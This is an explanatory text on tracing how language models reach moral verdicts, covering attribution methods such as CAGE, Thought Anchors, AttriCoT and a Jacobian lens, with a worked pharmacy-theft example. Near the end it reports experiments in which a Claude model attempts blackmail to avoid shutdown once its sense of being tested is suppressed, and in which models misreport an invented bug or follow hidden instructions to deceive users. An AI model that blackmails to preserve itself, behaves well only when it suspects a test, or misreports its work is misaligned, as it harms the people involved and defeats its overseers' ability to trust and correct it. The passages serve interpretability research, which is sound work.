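Together, the rows show that "morally" strengthens any evaluation, including that of a harvest. The first row alone would suggest that the word makes the model favour kindness and condemn cruelty. The difference for "morally" is largest for the moral pair, but so is the total, and the word accounts for half of the total in every row. By completeness, the last column equals the model's gap. Liga and colleagues found that with "morally" in the prompt, the gap really is largest for moral pairs and smallest for descriptive ones. Comparing the sizes of raw scores would therefore make almost any word look more important in moral prompts.

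The analyst should also replace the cue word, for example by changing "morally" to "socially". If the new word gets the same share of the total, the score reflects the request for a verdict and isn't evidence that the model treated the matter as a moral one. The words that describe the act need a similar check. A high score on "Stealing" might come from the wrong done to the owner or from a general response to bad conduct. Comparing its share with that of "Interrupting" in a prompt about manners would help distinguish the two.

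## What changes when the model reasons before it answers?

Many current models write a chain of thought before giving a verdict, and this reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Suppose a prompt states that a child is dying and that the pharmacy has plenty of the medicine, and asks whether stealing a dose is morally justified or wrong. The model writes, "A life is at stake. The pharmacy would lose very little. Stealing a dose is justified."

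When the model chooses "justified", its input contains the prompt and the two sentences it has just written. A gradient attribution for "justified" may assign most of the credit to "The pharmacy would lose very little", the sentence right before the verdict. An analyst who displays only the scores for the prompt leaves this out. Including the scores for the reasoning shows that the verdict depended on the model's own sentence, but not what led the model to write that sentence.

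The gradient also treats the model's written reasoning as fixed. It captures how "dying" affects the hidden states of later sentences, but not how it affects which sentences the model writes. If the child had been healthy, the model would probably not have written "A life is at stake", and the gradient does not reflect that.

### Tracing credit back to the prompt

One remedy is to score every sentence the model writes, as well as the verdict, and then chain the scores together. Walker and Ewetz (2025) do this in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* with CAGE, which can use any attribution method, including IG. CAGE scores each sentence the model wrote against everything that came before it, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The table shows invented shares for the pharmacy case and leaves out the question itself.

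| Text the model wrote | "A child is dying" | "The pharmacy has plenty" | "A life is at stake" | "It would lose very little" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A life is at stake" | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| "It would lose very little" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| "justified" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Going by the bottom row alone, the child's condition mattered three times as much as the pharmacy's supply. But the verdict took 0.6 of its credit from a sentence that came almost entirely from the supply. If $A_{ji}$ is the direct share of text $i$ in text $j$, the total share $T_{ji}$ adds every indirect route:

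$$T_{ji} = A_{ji} + \sum_k A_{jk} T_{ki}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The total for the child's condition is about 0.38, the sum of 0.15 directly, 0.2 × 0.9 through the first sentence, and 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 through both sentences. The total for the pharmacy's supply is about 0.62, so the order is reversed.

Walker and Ewetz compared these totals with direct scores on two Llama and two Qwen models. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. The biggest gains came with methods that replace sentences. With one of these, coverage on the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.20 to 0.46. With IG, coverage rose for two models and fell slightly for the other two.

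A method scores well on this test if it finds the sentences that the problem requires, whether or not the model used them. The inserted distractors consisted of the words "Unrelated sentence." The deletion tests are better evidence about the models. CAGE outperformed the other methods on all of them, though the average gains were smaller, at 16 per cent for arithmetic and 11 per cent for two tasks about finding information in a text.

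CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which is a serious drawback for studying moral reasoning. Suppose the model had also written "But the medicine belongs to the pharmacy", which made "justified" less likely. CAGE would attribute none of the verdict to that sentence, so the attribution would omit the main consideration against the theft. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would cancel and change sign as they pass along the chain, and they got worse results when they allowed negative scores.

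The rescaling also assigns all the credit to text. A model that learned in training to put life above property might write "A life matters more than property" whenever the two conflict. CAGE would still attribute the whole sentence to the prompt, because its shares must add up to 1.

### High scores at both ends

Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) used gradients in *GRAIL* to decide which parts of a mathematical solution to reinforce in training. They multiplied each token's embedding, entry by entry, by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and used the length of the resulting vector as the token's score. The average scores were U-shaped across the reasoning, with the highest in the first and last tenths.

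Their explanation is that position raises these scores regardless of content. Every later token can attend to the opening, which is also why attention sinks form there, and the closing words come just before the answer. They did not test this by moving sentences around, so some of the effect could come from content, since the opening of a solution often sets up the problem and the end often contains the result. But they had to correct for position in at least one case. They gave a neutral weight to the formatting marker that introduces the final answer, because it could get a high score just by being close to the answer.

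A moral chain of thought that begins by restating the case and ends by restating the conclusion could produce the same U-shaped pattern of scores. An analyst could compare each sentence's score with the average score at that position in many other chains. If "A life is at stake" came first and scored no higher than other opening sentences, its score would be little evidence that the child's life influenced the answer.

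Scores in the middle of the reasoning were more informative. They were higher in wrong solutions than in correct ones, and Pala and colleagues suspect that they mark where the reasoning went wrong. Training with the scores only on wrong solutions raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 62.0 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent with the scores only on correct solutions and 57.7 per cent with equal weights. The scores are therefore useful for training, but nobody checked whether the high-scoring tokens contained the errors.

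Heavy attribution to the last few sentences can also be a sign of poor reasoning. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) multiplied each attention weight by its gradient and averaged the results for every pair of steps. In the deeper layers, the model's closing summary drew on several earlier steps when the answer was right, but mostly on itself and the last few steps when the answer was wrong. Changing the models' attention and hidden states to preserve the influence of earlier steps improved accuracy on mathematics, science and coding.

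Moral verdicts have no answer key, so we can't sort the reasoning chains into right and wrong. If the verdict "justified" drew only on the last sentence of a chain, the model might have failed to carry the earlier considerations forward, or that sentence might have summarized them well.

### Rewriting the reasoning

An analyst can also change a sentence of the reasoning and see what happens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) stopped a model just before a given sentence and let it continue 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning and compared their final answers with those of 100 continuations from the original sentence:

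$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\, p(A \mid \text{a different sentence}) \;\|\; p(A \mid S) \,\big]$$

$A$ is the final answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. Suppose the model reaches "justified" in 85 of 100 continuations after "The pharmacy would lose very little", but in only 60 of 100 after a different sentence. The importance is then $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.85) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.15)$, or about 0.18. If the model reached "justified" 85 times in both cases, the sentence would have had no measurable effect on the verdict, even if it sounded persuasive.

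This test suits value-laden prompts because it needs no correct answer. It can also show that the model wrote a reason only after its verdict was mostly settled. But a low score doesn't prove that the consideration was irrelevant, because the model might leave out the pharmacy's loss at that point and mention it two sentences later.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 solutions of hard mathematics problems, all from one 14-billion-parameter model. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had more influence than sentences that carried out calculations. An older test, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, had ranked the calculations higher. The two results are compatible, since the model may need the calculation to get the answer but would nearly always do it once it had chosen a plan. In moral reasoning, a similar sentence might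 be "Let me consider who gets hurt", which gives no reason for or against the theft but could determine which reasons follow.

The average solution had 144 sentences, so testing all of them took about 14,000 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also tried a test that needed less compute. They blocked all attention to one sentence, kept the rest of the text the same, and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers expected some disagreement, because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

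AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deletes sentences instead. It removes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and records the log-probability of every later sentence. It then fits a linear model:

$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

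$\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ estimates how much prompt sentence $x_s$ helped produce written sentence $y_t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ does the same for an earlier written sentence $y_\tau$. In practice, Wei and colleagues divide the log-probability by the sentence's length. Unlike in CAGE, a coefficient can be negative, so a sentence about the pharmacy's property rights could count against "justified".

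| Method | What happens to the sentence | What happens to the text after it |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | It receives a score | Stays the same |
| Thought Anchors, resampling | The model writes a different one | The model writes it again |
| Thought Anchors, blocking | Later tokens cannot attend to it | Stays the same |
| AttriCoT | It is missing | Stays the same |

AttriCoT needs roughly one forward pass per sentence. On school mathematics problems, its scores were up to 15 to 30 per cent more faithful than those from blocking attention, depending on the model, and far more faithful than those from asking a language model which steps mattered. The faithfulness test also removes parts of the text, so it may favour AttriCoT, which works by deletion.

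Deleting or blocking a sentence in the model's reasoning can understate its influence if the later text stays the same. If an analyst deletes "A life is at stake" but leaves "Because of this, the loss to the pharmacy matters less", the second sentence still conveys that something outweighed the loss. The verdict may hardly change, even though the model would never have written the second sentence without the first.

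### How few sentences are enough?

Researchers can also test how many sentences of its reasoning a model can do without, rather than scoring each sentence. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) removed sentences from solutions to mathematics problems as long as the model still got the right answer at least four times out of five. The shortened text also had to remain reasonably probable for the model, which ruled out shortcuts such as stating only the answer. They measured the gradient of each sentence's probabilities with respect to every earlier sentence, and tried to remove the least influential sentences first.

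On one benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model needed 27.8 per cent of the sentences when plain gradients set the order, 29.2 per cent with gradient times input and 26.1 per cent with IG. The choice of gradient method made little difference to how many sentences could be removed, though the three methods may have kept different ones.

The result also doesn't show that gradients are good at finding the important sentences. Removing sentences in random order left 30.0 per cent, only slightly more than removing them in gradient order. On a harder benchmark, random order left less than gradient order for one of the five models (24.1 against 26.3 per cent). The procedure reruns the model after every removal and puts the sentence back if the answers get worse, so even a poor ranking ends with a fairly small set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked the sentences by reading them, left 41.6 per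 cent, more than random order did.

The hidden states contained better information about which sentences the model could do without. A small classifier using them distinguished removable sentences from essential ones with an accuracy of 80 per cent or more, while Gemini reached at most about 60 per cent from the text. The classifier used only the hidden states of the sentence itself, before the model had written anything that relied on it. It did about as well when random order determined the labels, so it was not just detecting large gradients. This shows that the hidden states contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. The same limit applies to the moral categories that Liga and colleagues could read from hidden states.

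Nikankin and colleagues also altered one sentence at a time and found that this seldom affected the answer, because the rest of the reasoning made up for it. A moral chain of thought may be just as repetitive. An analyst who shortened it as far as possible without changing the verdict might be left with only "A life is at stake." That would show the sentence is enough to produce the verdict, but the model could still have relied on the pharmacy's small loss when it wrote the full text.

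None of these studies tested moral reasoning. They used tasks in mathematics, science, logic, coding and fact-finding, which have right answers, and several of the tests depend on having a right answer. Moral reasoning may also be more loosely structured. A line of a calculation uses the result of the previous line, but a model can consider the child's welfare and then the pharmacy's rights without the second thought depending on the first. A chained score would still connect the two thoughts if the first made the wording of the second more likely.

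### Steps the model never writes

A model can also take a step without writing it down, like the step through Texas that Arora and colleagues found when a model answered the question about Dallas. An attribution graph can show such a step by using gradients to link the words of the prompt to features or neurons inside the model, then to later ones, and finally to the answer.

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and somebody has to label its features. The Jacobian lens, which Liga and colleagues used to find a direction for morality, gives its results in ordinary words: it estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the lens and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models.

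Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the final hidden state at the same token or a later one. The lens averages the gradients between them over many positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by this matrix, then applies the model's usual last steps, normalisation and the output matrix $W$:

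$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a list of words ranked by probability. If the hidden state at "Dallas" makes the model more likely to output "Texas" across many contexts, "Texas" should rank high, even when the next word is something else.

A word score describes how "dying" affected "justified" in one prompt. The lens uses the same kind of gradient but averages it over many unrelated texts, which removes effects specific to the prompt. Its readings are therefore less accurate for any single answer, but they mean roughly the same thing everywhere. An older method, the logit lens, skips the matrix $J_\ell$ and applies the output matrix directly. It works well in the last layers but is less reliable in earlier ones.

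### From spider to ant

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model was using it, the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant". Each word has a direction $v$ in the hidden state. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the amounts of each in the hidden state are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The exchange is

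$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the hidden state contained 3 units of "spider" and 0 of "ant", it would afterwards contain 0 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything outside these two directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated step produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so the models seem to work out the animal first and then use it to find the number. If the direction for "ant" simply contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

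They also built a representation of each unstated step without using the lens, by averaging hidden states from several prompts that implied the step. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of this representation's variance lay along the lens directions. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, and swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent. When they kept the rest from affecting the lens directions later on, swapping it changed the answer in only 6 per cent.

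These experiments go further than word scores because they identify a reasoning step that no token states and show that the answer depends on it. The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token. This harmed answers to mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. A model that writes "A life is at stake" may therefore depend less on its hidden states to carry that information.

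### What the lens misses

The lens has directions only for single-token words. "Theft" may have one, but "the owner did not consent" would have to appear as separate words, if at all. The readings also don't show how the words relate to each other. A list containing "owner", "child" and "loss" would look the same whether the owner lost the medicine or the child lost a parent. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

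A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the answer. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whichever task followed. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish. So if "harm" appeared in the lens while a model was judging the theft, an analyst would need to intervene on it to learn whether it affected the verdict.

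The swaps also fail fairly often. When the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. A failed swap is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use a concept, since the model may represent it in a form the lens doesn't capture.

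### Has anyone found an unstated moral step?

The lens shows value-laden words that the model does not write. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and the pain is gone. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". With a normal dose of 1,000 milligrams, it showed "safe". This resembles an unstated consideration, but the researchers did not remove it to see whether the advice changed.

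Another experiment concerned disputed choices, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The researchers first asked Sonnet 4.5 which option it preferred, then began its reply for it with the other option. "BUT" became far more prominent in the lens than when the reply began with the preferred option. Yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred. An analyst who applied CAGE or AttriCoT to that argument could trace every sentence accurately and still miss the conflict. Again, nobody tested whether the "BUT" had any effect.

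In a third case, the researchers did intervene. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 trials, and it often wrote that the situation was clearly a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail 13 times. Suspecting a test therefore influenced its behaviour, but that suspicion is a belief about the situation, not a moral reason against blackmail. In most of the other trials, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

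The closest thing to a moral reasoning step that causally affects what the model does comes from a training experiment. Researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for one, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Graders scored the reports from 0 for openly admitting that the bug was invented to 1 for presenting it as real.

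| Model | Average dishonesty | After removing ethics-related directions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Training made words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appear in the lens before the model started its report. Removing the directions for 176 such words undid most of the improvement but made no difference to the untrained model, so damage from the removal cannot explain the result. In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, the removal undid less of the improvement. Training had lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and the removal raised it to 0.23.

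This is good evidence that unwritten, ethics-related content can affect what a model does, but it doesn't identify a step of moral reasoning. The researchers removed many directions together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. A word such as "ethical" may, like the cue word "morally", make the model respond in a principled way without representing who would be deceived or harmed. Training also put this content in the model, and the untrained model's honesty in the first test did not depend on it. None of these experiments shows that a particular unstated consideration, such as the owner's loss, produced a model's moral verdict.

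Such a test seems possible. Suppose a prompt says that Ann told Ben she would drive him to hospital on Friday, that Ben cancelled his taxi, and that Ann went to the beach instead. The prompt never uses the word "promise", but the word could appear in the lens while the model judges Ann. The analyst could swap "promise" for "prediction" and see whether the verdict moves away from "wrong". As with the spider, this swap should take effect earlier in the network than directly swapping "wrong" and "acceptable". It should also change the answer to a factual question about what Ann had given Ben. If it softened the verdict on an act of cruelty that involved no promise, the direction would probably represent general disapproval rather than the promise.
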